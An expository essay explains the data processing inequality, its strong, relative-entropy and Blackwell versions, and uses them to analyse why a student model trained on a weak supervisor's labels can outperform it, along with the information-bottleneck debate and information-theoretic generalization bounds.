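# The data processing inequality and whether a weak supervisor can teach a stronger learner

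## The question and the ideas it rests on

The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information the data carry about their source. It comes from information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, sharpening a blurred photograph cannot restore detail that the blur destroyed if the sharpening uses only the photograph itself.

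One finding in machine learning looks like a counterexample to the data processing inequality. Engineers use one trained model, the weak supervisor, to label data and then train a more capable model, the student, on those labels. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this practice increasingly common in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*. The student often ends up more accurate than the supervisor, even though the labels contain the supervisor's mistakes and the student never sees the true answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, after they trained OpenAI's GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much smaller GPT-2 and the student outperformed its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the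 result counterintuitive because the training explicitly fits the strong model to the weak model's labels.

The question mattered to Burns and colleagues because developers steer current models largely by having people rate their output, which works as long as people can tell good output from bad. Nobody can reliably rate a million lines of complicated code, so a person rating such work becomes the weak supervisor. If the inequality capped a student at its supervisor's level, there would be little point in trying to get more than human-level work from human-level labels.

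### Training and labels

A large language model starts with pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. The network learns a great deal about language, facts and reasoning this way, without being trained for any particular task.

Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is much smaller. The developer continues training the pretrained network on examples of one task, each an input x with an answer y. This training adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the average of log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to answer y on input x. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* that each example only makes the supplied answer more probable, and that no signal enters beyond the dataset. In the usual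 weak-to-strong experiment, researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers, have it label new examples, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels.

A hard label is a single answer, such as "this review is positive". A soft label is a probability, such as "positive, 0.7", which also records the supervisor's confidence. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for language tasks and hard ones for chess puzzles, where the supervisor supplied only the move it ranked highest. Rounding a soft label produces the hard one and discards the confidence, so the soft label always carries at least as much information. Training on soft labels can still give worse results. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) contrasts weak supervision with ordinary distillation, in which a strong teacher trains a smaller student. It describes the strong teacher's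 probabilities as reliable and informative, whereas a weak teacher's probabilities for the answers it did not choose are often noise, and a student that matches them closely may overfit to that noise.

### Measuring information

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a random variable, which for a variable T with possible values t is

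H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a two-headed coin has none. Shannon's example of zero entropy is a machine that computes the digits of π, because it can produce only one message. The true labelling rule for a task may also be fixed, so to speak of information about it, one has to treat it as uncertain and assign a probability to each rule that might be correct.

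Conditional entropy, H(T | L), is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, once L is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(T;L) = H(T) − H(T | L).

The mutual information between T and L is the average number of bits by which knowing L reduces uncertainty about T. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when T and L are independent. It is also symmetric, so knowing T reduces uncertainty about L by the same amount.

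Suppose T is a fair bit, say whether some statement is true, and L is a noisy copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time at random. Before anyone looks at L, the uncertainty about T is 1 bit. After a look, one value of T has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits.

So I(T;L) ≈ 0.531, which means that a label that is right nine times in ten carries only a little over half a bit. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives the general formula for this noisy copy as 1 − h(δ), where δ is the error rate and h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. For a 1% error rate, Shannon calculated 0.919 bits per symbol. This is lower than the 0.99 obtained by subtracting the errors, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong.

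Conditional mutual information, I(T;L | K) = H(T | K) − H(T | L, K), measures how much L adds about T for someone who already has K. Prior knowledge K can make L less informative, because the two may overlap, but it can also make L more informative. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) gives a three-bit example. Let T and K be independent fair bits, and let L be 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ. Neither L nor K alone reveals anything about T, but anyone who has both can work out T exactly, so I(T;L) = 0 while I(T;L | K) = 1.

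The last idea is the Markov chain. A → B → C means that C depends on A only through B: once B is known, learning A as well would not change the probabilities of C. Equivalently, I(A;C | B) = 0. In Tulsiani's description, one draws B with knowledge of A, and then draws C with knowledge of B but not of the history behind it. The data processing inequality, whose proof takes a few lines, applies to exactly this arrangement:

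if A → B → C is a Markov chain, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B).

To see the data processing inequality in the noisy bit example, let Z be a copy of L with its own independent 10% error rate. Z matches T when both copying steps are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The information about T falls from 0.531 bits in L to about 0.320 bits in Z.

### The argument that a student cannot win

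Weak supervision looks like a chain of the same kind, with one more link:

T → W → L → Z.

T is the target the student should learn, such as the true labelling rule. W is the weak supervisor, which has some information about T from its own training. L is the set of weak labels that W produces, and Z is the student after training on them. Training also involves randomness in the network's starting values and the order of the examples, but Li and colleagues note that this randomness adds no information about T unless something links it to T. The student receives the inputs along with the labels, and the argument rests on the assumption that the inputs alone reveal nothing about T.

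Two applications of the inequality give

I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;L) ≤ I(T;W).

The naive argument is that the student cannot do better than the supervisor, because it has only the labels to go on and so knows no more about the target than the supervisor does. Li and colleagues set out the core of this reasoning for synthetic data (training data produced by an automated pipeline), then reject it as "too pessimistic" to explain why such data so often help. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, likewise report that developers keep finding synthetic data useful even though the inequality appears to imply that they add nothing.

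A different argument leads to a similar conclusion and is easily confused with this one. The LessWrong post *weak to strong generalization* (2025) starts from the idea that a strong model can represent anything a weak one can, so with enough labels it should learn to imitate the weak model, including its errors. This argument concerns what the training rewards, and it would apply even if the labels contained all the relevant information about the target. The data processing inequality therefore has no bearing on it.

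The theorem used in the naive argument is sound. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes the data processing inequality as a theorem about random variables "under a specified joint distribution", and the argument's problems begin with how that distribution is specified.

Take the claim that the student has only the labels to go on. The chain needs it in a strict form: given L, the trained student Z must have no further dependence on T. Li and colleagues call a pipeline like this information-closed. A pretrained student plainly does not fit the description, since it has been through a large part of the world's text before it meets the first weak label. Write P for this prior knowledge. The student is then a product of L and P together, and the bound that applies is

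I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;L,P),

whose right-hand side can be larger than I(T;W). Burns and colleagues explain their result in this spirit. On their account the supervisor does not have to teach the student a new ability, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". The LessWrong post compares the student to someone with a textbook full of typos: a reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot reproduce most of the typos, and learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. How much of the student's success comes from P in any real case is an empirical matter, and the corrected bound does not settle it.

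The step from "knows no more" to "cannot do better" is weaker than it looks, because information and accuracy are different measures. In Shannon's extreme case, someone who ignores the message and flips a coin gets half the symbols right but receives no information. Conversely, a supervisor that answers every yes-or-no question wrongly has zero accuracy, yet its labels carry the full bit, and a student that knew to reverse them would be right every time. Real supervisors are less extreme, but the same difference appears in ordinary regression problems. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The student does better when its model cannot represent the largest component of the supervisors' error, because training then filters that component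 out.

Zeinalpour and Najafi give an example that pretraining cannot explain, because their student has none. A teacher fits a linear rule to noisy data. A student with the same kind of model and the same training method then fits the teacher's predictions on fresh inputs. The student's average error is lower than the teacher's for an intermediate number of these inputs, but fewer provide too little signal and more lead it to reproduce the teacher's noise. The fresh inputs are independent of the target, so the Markov chain holds and the student has no more information about the target than the teacher, even when it predicts better. This is consistent with the inequality, which limits the information anyone could extract from the teacher, because the teacher's own predictions need not make the best use of that information.

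Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out, which can be more than a real observer knows. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses encrypted text as an example. Encrypting a message with a known, reversible code destroys no information, so the encrypted and plain messages have the same mutual information with any label one might want to predict, such as the message's topic. But a person can predict the topic only from the plain one. Decryption is a form of processing that increases the information a reader can use without changing the mutual information.

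Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in board games by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. The rules and the learning procedure both have short descriptions, so on the classical measures AlphaZero appears to have learned almost nothing, which Finzi and colleagues think is clearly wrong. Similarly, a student with more computing power than its supervisor might work out consequences of the labels that the supervisor had enough information to derive but never managed to compute.

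## The inequality, its proof and its exact conditions

The data processing inequality applies to any three random variables X, Y and Z that form a Markov chain X → Y → Z. In weak supervision X is the target, Y the set of weak labels and Z the trained student, but the theorem holds for any source, any data and any processing, random or deterministic:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, by which the information that two variables together carry about X equals the information in the first plus whatever the second adds once the first is known. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, apply the rule to I(X;Y,Z), the information about X in Y and Z together, once starting with Y and once starting with Z.

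1. With Y first, I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z | Y).
2. With Z first, I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y | Z).
3. Because X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, Z adds nothing about X for someone who has Y, so I(X;Z | Y) = 0.
4. Equating the two expansions gives I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y | Z).
5. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Line 4 is more precise than the inequality because it gives the exact loss, I(X;Y | Z), which is the information Y still provides about X once Z is known.

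For example, let X be the fair bit from before and Y its copy with a 10% error rate, which carries 0.531 bits about X. Let Z be a copy of Y that is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the first error. Z differs from X when exactly one of the two copying steps goes wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. With h again standing for the entropy of a biased coin,

I(X;Z) = 1 − h(0.26) ≈ 0.173 bits.

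The second step has destroyed about 0.358 bits, roughly two thirds of what Y carried.

The arrows in a Markov chain need not follow cause and effect. If X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, then so is Z → Y → X, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(Y;Z) as well. In a longer chain, the two ends share no more information than any two adjacent variables in it. So in the chain T → W → L → Z from target to student, the student's information about the target cannot exceed I(W;L), the information the labels carry about the supervisor, even if the supervisor has complete information about the target.

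### When processing loses nothing

Line 4 also shows that the inequality holds with equality exactly when the loss I(X;Y | Z) is zero. Y then adds no information about X once Z is known, so X → Z → Y is also a Markov chain. Statisticians call such a Z a sufficient statistic of Y for X.

Lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago illustrate this with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be p₁ or p₂. X is this probability, Y is a sequence of n tosses, and Z is the number of heads. If the coin's probability of heads is p, a particular sequence with k heads has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which depends on k but not on the order of the tosses. Given k, every order is equally likely for both coins, so the order doesn't help tell them apart. With ten tosses, counting heads reduces 1,024 possible sequences to 11 possible counts and loses no information about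 X.

Sufficiency is relative to a target. The number of heads is sufficient for the coin's bias, but not for whether the first toss landed heads. Rounding a supervisor's soft labels to hard ones loses no information about the correct answer only if all the soft labels that round to "positive" imply the same probability that the correct answer is positive, and likewise for "negative". If answers given with 0.9 confidence are right more often than answers given with 0.6, rounding loses information.

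### How much a noisy step must destroy

Since the basic inequality allows equality, it cannot show how much information a noisy step has to lose. A strong data processing inequality can. It applies when the step from Y to Z is a known channel, meaning a fixed rule that gives the probability of each output for each input, and it has the form

I(X;Z) ≤ η · I(X;Y).

The number η is the channel's contraction coefficient. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, show that it equals the largest ratio of I(X;Z) to I(X;Y) over all sources X and all ways of producing Y from X, so it depends only on the channel. For a channel that flips a bit with probability δ, Rudolf Ahlswede and Péter Gács found that η = (1 − 2δ)².

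In the example, the second channel flips the bit with probability 0.2, so η = (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. Z can therefore carry at most 0.36 × 0.531 ≈ 0.191 bits about X, and it carries 0.173. The bound is not exact here because η is the largest fraction of the information that the channel can preserve, which it approaches when Y is a very poor copy of X. If Y is wrong 40% of the time, it carries about 0.0290 bits about X and Z carries about 0.0104, a ratio of 0.358.

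The coefficients multiply along a chain. If five successive copying steps each have a 20% error rate, at most 0.36⁵ of the original information survives, or about 0.6%. Repetition reduces this loss. When the evidence about X is spread over n bits and the channel acts on each independently, the coefficient for the whole group is at most 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ, according to the textbook by Polyanskiy and Wu. For five bits and η = 0.36, this bound is about 0.89, so noise that removes most of the information from a single bit may remove little from a message that repeats the bit.

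This form of the inequality adds nothing for channels with a coefficient of 1. A channel with finitely many inputs and outputs has a coefficient of 1 exactly when some two of its inputs can never produce the same output, so that a sender who used only those two would never cause an error. Rounding is such a channel, because soft labels of 0.1 and 0.9 always give different hard labels. Rounding may still lose information in a particular case, but there is no minimum fraction above zero that it loses for every source.

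### Comparing two distributions

A second version of the theorem concerns relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y)/Q(y)].

Relative entropy is zero when P and Q are the same, and it grows as observations drawn from P become easier to distinguish from observations drawn from Q. Suppose that Y might follow either P or Q, and that the same channel turns Y into Z in both cases. Then

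D(P_Z‖Q_Z) ≤ D(P_Y‖Q_Y).

The proof again expands one quantity, the relative entropy between the two joint distributions of Y and Z, in two ways. Taking Y first gives only D(P_Y‖Q_Y), because the channel from Y to Z is the same in both cases. Taking Z first gives D(P_Z‖Q_Z) plus a nonnegative term, so D(P_Z‖Q_Z) is at most D(P_Y‖Q_Y).

This version implies the one for mutual information because I(X;Y) is the average, over the values of X, of the relative entropy between the distribution of Y given X and the distribution of Y when X is unknown. In the running example, Y matches X with probability 0.9, and each value of Y has probability 0.5 when X is unknown, so the relative entropy is 0.531 bits. The second channel changes 0.9 to 0.74 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which reduces the relative entropy to 0.173 bits. Both figures are the same as before.

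### Blackwell's version for decisions

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell supplied a version of the inequality that measures how well a task can be performed, which mutual information and relative entropy do not. In Blackwell's theory, an experiment is a rule that assigns a probability distribution over observations to each possible state of the world. A weak supervisor's labelling is an experiment, with the target as the unknown state. Experiment B is a garbling of experiment A if B's observations can be produced by adding noise to A's without knowing the state. The Bayes risk of an experiment is the lowest average loss achievable by acting on its observations, for a given prior and a given loss for each mistake. Garbling an experiment can never lower its Bayes risk.

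van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, gives a very short proof. Anyone who has A's observations can add the noise and then apply whatever rule they would have used on B's. Every strategy open to someone with B is therefore also open to someone with A, and the minimum over a larger set of strategies cannot be higher. In the running example, the best guess about X from Y is wrong 10% of the time and the best guess from Z 26% of the time.

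Blackwell also proved the converse. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states the full theorem: B is a garbling of A if and only if every Bayesian decision maker can do at least as well with A as with B in every decision problem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the converse geometrically for a finite number of states. If B is not a garbling of A, then B's table of probabilities lies outside the convex set of tables that garbling A can produce. A hyperplane separates B's table from that set, and its coefficients give the payoffs of a decision problem in which B is the better experiment.

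Mutual information ranks any two experiments, but Blackwell's criterion often leaves them unranked. An example from van Rooyen has two sources of labels for a population of two equal groups. The first source is wrong 10% of the time for everyone. The second is always right about group one and wrong 20% of the time about group two. (van Rooyen uses a general error rate ε; 10% is an illustration.) If the state is the correct label together with the person's group, the first source carries 0.531 bits about it and the second 0.639. Yet someone who cares only about group two should prefer the first source, so neither source is a garbling (a noisy version) of the other. Higher mutual information therefore does not guarantee better decisions on every task. That guarantee requires the stronger condition that the less informative source be a garbling of the other.

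### Rules that a decision maker cannot change

Blackwell's result assumes that the decision maker may use any rule. Real decision makers work under constraints, but van Rooyen proves that the inequality still holds when the constraints are on the overall strategy, meaning the probabilities of each action in each state of the world. This large class includes unbiasedness and several definitions of fairness. If a rule applied to the noisy data satisfies such a constraint, then adding the same noise to the clean data and applying the same rule produces exactly the same strategy. That strategy also satisfies the constraint, so the noisy data cannot allow a better result than the clean data.

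A fairness constraint can make one source much worse than another, even if both allow the same error rate without it. In the two-group example, both sources allow an error rate of 10% when decisions are unconstrained. Suppose the decision maker must also satisfy equalized odds, which requires that people with the same correct label have the same chance of each decision whatever their group. The first source still allows 10%, but with the second, the only permitted rules ignore the labels entirely and are wrong half the time.

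The inequality does fail when the rule is fixed in advance and makes poor use of the data. Take someone who always does the opposite of what the label suggests. Acting on Y this person is wrong 90% of the time, but acting on the noisier Z only 74% of the time, so the noise helps. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study less perverse cases, such as a regulator that applies a prespecified test to a company's trial data, or a frozen prediction model that receives new measurements. They split the expected loss into two parts:

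loss under the fixed rule = Bayes risk + incompatibility cost.

The incompatibility cost is the excess loss from using this rule instead of the best one. Garbling cannot lower the Bayes risk, but it can lower the incompatibility cost by more than it raises the Bayes risk. For the contrarian, the Bayes risk rises from 0.10 to 0.26 while the incompatibility cost falls from 0.80 to 0.48.

Iqbal and Rainforth also prove exactly when this can happen, for rules that depend on the data only through the posterior, the updated probability of each state. More informative data never hurt if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of the posterior, meaning that its value at an average of several posteriors is never below the average of its values at each. Concavity matters because garbling averages posteriors together. If b is the probability that X = 1, the best rule's expected loss,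 min(b, 1 − b), is concave, but the contrarian's, max(b, 1 − b), is not. More informative data can also hurt when the updating is faulty. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) reports the economist Mark Whitmeyer's result that, for each of a broad class of alternatives to Bayes' rule, there is a decision problem in which a more informative experiment leads to a lower payoff.

In these terms, the linear student that Zeinalpour and Najafi studied outperformed its teacher because training removed part of the teacher's incompatibility cost. Training could not lower the Bayes risk, because the teacher's answers were the student's only source of information.

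### A second source of information

The bound for a pretrained student, I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;L,P), is one case of a general rule. Let P be side information, meaning any second source about X that does not pass through Y, and let Z be the result of processing Y and P together. The chain is then X → (Y,P) → Z, and the chain rule splits the bound into two parts:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y,P) = I(X;P) + I(X;Y | P).

The right-hand side is the information from the second source plus the information Y adds once that source is known. Li and colleagues expand the same kind of total in the opposite order, with the training data first, to isolate what an external signal adds beyond the data.

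Even poor side information raises the bound. Let Y be a copy of a fair bit with a 10% error rate, and let P be another copy with an independent 30% error rate. Alone, P carries 1 − h(0.3) ≈ 0.119 bits of information about the fair bit. Given P, Y adds about 0.456 bits, less than the 0.531 it carries alone, because the information in the two copies overlaps. A processor with both sources can therefore have at most about 0.575 bits, which exceeds the 0.531 bits in Y without violating the inequality. A processor that ignores P is still limited to 0.531 bits.

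### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem's only condition on how Z arises is that X, Y and Z form a Markov chain, meaning that Z depends on X only through Y. Xie, in lecture slides from Duke University, gives an example that violates this condition. X and Y are independent coin tosses, scored 0 or 1, and Z is their sum. Y carries no information about X, but Z carries half a bit, because a sum of 0 or 2 reveals X and a sum of 1 leaves it uncertain. Anyone who took Z for a processed version of Y alone would think that the inequality had failed. A similar mistake is possible in machine learning, for instance if the answers to a test appear in the student's pretraining text.

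All these versions also assume unlimited computation. The proof of Blackwell's version, for instance, assumes that the decision maker can carry out any processing before acting. An observer without the computing power for that processing cannot copy the strategy of someone who receives its result. Van Rooyen leaves computational constraints to future work.

The target must also have a probability distribution, but a task may have only one correct labelling rule. T is then fixed and has zero entropy, so I(T;L) and I(T;Z) are both zero and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, whatever the student has learned. Any nonzero value depends on the prior someone chooses over the rules that might be correct. If the bit X in the running example equals 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, Y carries 0.211 bits about it and Z carries 0.064, both less than half the earlier figures.

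The prior on X changes how much information Y and Z carry about X, but Z never carries more than Y. The Markov condition depends on how Z arises from Y and not on the probabilities of X, so the inequality holds for every prior. Similarly, in Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook treatment of sufficient statistics, the unknown parameter "need not be a random variable", and a statistic is sufficient exactly when the inequality holds with equality under every prior. The relative-entropy version needs no prior because it compares two candidate targets directly. The relative entropy between the distributions of Y for X = 1 and for X = 0 is 2.54 bits, and between those of Z it is 0.72 bits, whatever the prior.

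This reply defends the theorem but not every conclusion that people might draw from it about a single task. The inequality limits how closely a student's output can follow the target as the target varies. It does not limit accuracy on one fixed target, where a training method may simply have a built-in preference that suits the task. For example, a student that ignores its labels and always produces the same rule is perfectly accurate if that rule happens to be correct. Its output still carries no information about the target under any prior, because it would have produced that rule whatever the truth was. One experiment in which a student beats its supervisor therefore cannot contradict the theorem. A violation would require a specified range of possible targets, and a student that tracked them more closely than all its sources together allow.

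## Information in the layers and weights of a trained network

The data processing inequality applies to two chains of information in a neural network. When a trained network processes an input, information passes from layer to layer. During training, information passes from the target to the examples, and from the examples to the weights, which are the network's adjustable parameters. Each chain has led to a theory of why networks do well on examples they have never seen, though these theories mostly cover training on correct labels.

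### The layers

A layer is a list of numbers, its activations, which the network computes from the layer before. Let X be an input such as a photograph, Y its correct label, R₁ and R₂ the activations of two successive layers, and Ŷ the network's answer. With the weights fixed, each layer depends on the input only through the previous layer. So Y → X → R₁ → R₂ → Ŷ is a Markov chain, and

I(X;Y) ≥ I(R₁;Y) ≥ I(R₂;Y) ≥ I(Ŷ;Y).

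*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) points out that no layer holds more information about the label than the input does, and that no later layer can recover what an earlier one has lost. Yet the label is much easier to read off the last layer than off the raw pixels. One way to describe this gain is that processing increases the usable information about the label. Tishby and Zaslavsky instead described layers as improving on the input by discarding whatever is irrelevant to the label.

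There is plenty to discard. A label with ten equally likely values carries about 3.32 bits, and a photograph carries vastly more. The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby had earlier developed with colleagues, scores a representation R by

I(X;R) − β I(R;Y),

where a lower score is better and β is the number of bits about the input that one bit about the label is worth. The data processing inequality gives I(R;Y) ≤ I(X;R), so if β is 1 or less, no representation scores better than an empty one. As β grows, the best representation keeps more of the label information, and in the limit it keeps all of it in as few bits as possible.

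The argument for discarding information is statistical. An estimate of I(R;Y) from n examples can be too high by an amount of order K/√n, where K is the number of values R takes. If R retains b bits about the input, K is effectively roughly 2ᵇ. Each additional bit therefore doubles the possible error, and offsetting that increase takes four times as many examples. Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression is necessary for generalization, meaning good performance on new examples as well as the training ones. But their bound describes the worst case, so a large bound does not prove that an actual network will generalize badly.

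Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for this compression in a small network whose layers narrowed from twelve neurons to two. Each neuron applied an activation function, tanh, to its combined inputs, giving an output between −1 and 1. The 4,096 possible inputs were equally likely, so H(X) was 12 bits, and the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about a yes-or-no label, Y. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and used the binned activations to calculate how much each layer revealed about X and Y during training.

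Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that training had two phases. In the first and shorter one, the layers gained information about the label. In the second, which took up most of the training, the layers lost information about the input. They attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. They believed that this compression was largely why the networks did not overfit, which happens when a network fits accidents of its training examples and does worse on new ones.

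### The dispute over compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases and then changed one part of the setup at a time. They first replaced tanh with ReLU, a widely used activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression disappeared from the ReLU layers, where information about the input rose throughout training. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU, even with a different method of estimating information.

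A model with a single hidden neuron shows why. The neuron multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight w and applies tanh, and the output is sorted into the 30 bins. While w is small, increasing it spreads the outputs over more bins, and the measured information rises. But every weighted input above about 1.7 ends up in the top bin, and every one below about −1.7 in the bottom bin. At w = 20 about 93% of inputs are in one of these two bins, and as w grows further the measured information falls towards 1 bit, the information in a coin flip. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading out as w grows. Since weights usually grow during training, the measured information in tanh neurons rises and then falls.

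The randomness of training also mattered little. When Saxe and colleagues removed it by training on the whole dataset at every step, the tanh networks still compressed. Compression and generalization did not go together either, since some tanh networks compressed while overfitting and some linear networks generalized well without compressing. Consistent with part of the original intuition, a linear network trained on a task with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs lost information about the irrelevant ones. Its total information about the input did not fall, and the loss happened while the network was fitting the labels, with no separate compression phase.

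The measurements also have a more basic problem. In a deterministic network the activations are a function of the input, so H(R | X) = 0 and I(X;R) = H(R). Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, almost every choice of weights gives each input on a finite list its own distinct activations, which therefore identify the input exactly. In the network with 4,096 possible inputs, the true value of I(X;R) was therefore 12 bits in every layer throughout training. Even a layer of two neurons can hold 12 bits, because a real number has unlimited precision. By the same reasoning, every layer had the full 0.99 bits about the label before training began. The inequalities along the chain all hold as equalities, so they give no information about what the network has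 learned.

If the inputs vary continuously, I(X;R) is infinite. If one neuron's activation is rounded to m equally likely intervals, the rounded value carries log₂ m bits about the input, and the unrounded activation must carry at least as much. Since m can be arbitrarily large, no finite value of I(X;R) is large enough. The binned estimate is finite only because of the bins, and it changes with the bin width.

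The measured fall during training was therefore a fall in the spread of the activations over the bins. Goldfeld and colleagues tested this by adding a little random noise to every neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and allows it to vary. In the tanh network, information about the input rose as the activations spread out, then fell once inputs with the same label began to cluster. Constraining the weights to prevent tight clusters removed almost all the compression, and the constrained network classified 98% of new examples correctly, compared with 97% without the constraint. Clustering also produced compression in a linear network and in a small example with a variant of ReLU, so compression does not require tanh.

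Later work largely accepts this diagnosis. Schwartz-Ziv's own doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), reports the proof that binning measures clustering. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) states that the compression in tanh networks was not a genuine information-theoretic effect. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) treats the debate as historical. Researchers still disagree about how common compression is, partly because they measure different things. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists findings on both sides, including compression in ReLU networks when the input contains irrelevant information.

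Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, kept the information finite by studying layers whose neurons output only 0 or 1, so that a layer of d neurons holds at most d bits. Estimates can still mislead, because with 10,000 test images they cannot exceed log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, however much the layer holds. Nothnagel and Geiger trust estimates from that many images only for layers of up to about ten neurons. They trained 375 networks on four datasets, and in a large majority of their experiments, information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. But networks that retained less information did not consistently generalize better, and the relationship varied with the task, the architecture and the regularization (constraints on training meant to prevent overfitting).

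The strongest recent support for the bottleneck account comes from language models. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, report that pretraining first expands a model's representations and then slowly compresses them towards the bottleneck's theoretical limit. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters compressed poorly late in training. Across six families of models, those closer to the limit tended to score better on six benchmarks. But the paper estimates information with a softened form of binning, which measures how representations are spread over a sphere, so Goldfeld and colleagues' objection probably applies too. That spread may well predict performance even if the models lose no information.

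### The weights

The chain through the layers takes the weights as given. To study what training put into them, one has to treat the weights as random as well, since they depend on which examples happened to be in the training sample. If the network starts without prior knowledge, the second chain is

target → sample → weights,

and the data processing inequality limits the weights' information about the target to what the sample contains. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, use another quantity from this chain, I(sample;weights). It counts everything the weights reveal about the sample, including accidents unrelated to the target, and Xu and Raginsky prove that a network whose weights reveal little cannot overfit much.

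Their theorem concerns the generalization gap, which is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on the training examples. If the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, then

|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² · I(sample;weights) / n).

Information here is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The number σ limits how much the loss varies from example to example. For any loss between 0 and 1, such as the rate of wrong answers, σ = 1/2 is large enough.

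The proof compares two situations. In one, the weights are evaluated on the sample that produced them. In the other, they are evaluated on a fresh, independent sample, where the average loss is by definition the loss on new examples. Mutual information is the relative entropy between these two joint distributions of sample and weights, and relative entropy limits how much an average can differ between two distributions. Write g for the size of the expected gap. A standard inequality gives, for every positive number λ,

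I(sample;weights) ≥ λg − λ²σ²/(2n).

The right-hand side is largest at λ = ng/σ², where it equals ng²/(2σ²). Solving for g gives the theorem.

Suppose that the weights contain 50 nats about a sample of 1,000 examples, and that the loss is the error rate. Then

√(2 × 0.25 × 50 / 1,000) = √0.025 ≈ 0.16.

If the weights hold 50 nats of information about a sample of a thousand training examples, a network with 5% error on those examples would have at most about 21% on new ones, on average over training samples. Fifty nats is about 72 bits, which is very little for a thousand examples. Once the weights hold 2,000 nats, the bound on the gap between the two error rates reaches 1 and is useless, because error rates cannot differ by more than that. A small gap does not mean the network is accurate, since weights chosen at random, without regard to the sample, have an average gap of zero.

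The data processing inequality extends the theorem to anything computed from the weights. Rounding the weights to save memory, deleting some of them or adding noise cannot increase their information about the sample, so the bound of 0.16 still applies. Xu and Raginsky add that strong data processing inequalities can tighten this bound. If the noise has a contraction coefficient of 0.36, at most 18 of the 50 nats remain and the bound falls to about 0.095, though the training error may rise.

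This assumes that the later processing doesn't use the sample again. If it does, any new information it takes from the sample adds to the total, by the chain rule. For example, an engineer might make ten compressed versions of a network and keep the one with the lowest training error. That choice adds at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, so the bound rises only from 0.158 to 0.162.

The weights have the same problem as the layers. If training is deterministic and the weights vary continuously with the examples, I(sample;weights) can be infinite. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) notes that the bound is then vacuous, and describes an earlier refinement that measures the weights' information about one example at a time. The average of these single-example bounds is never worse than the original bound.

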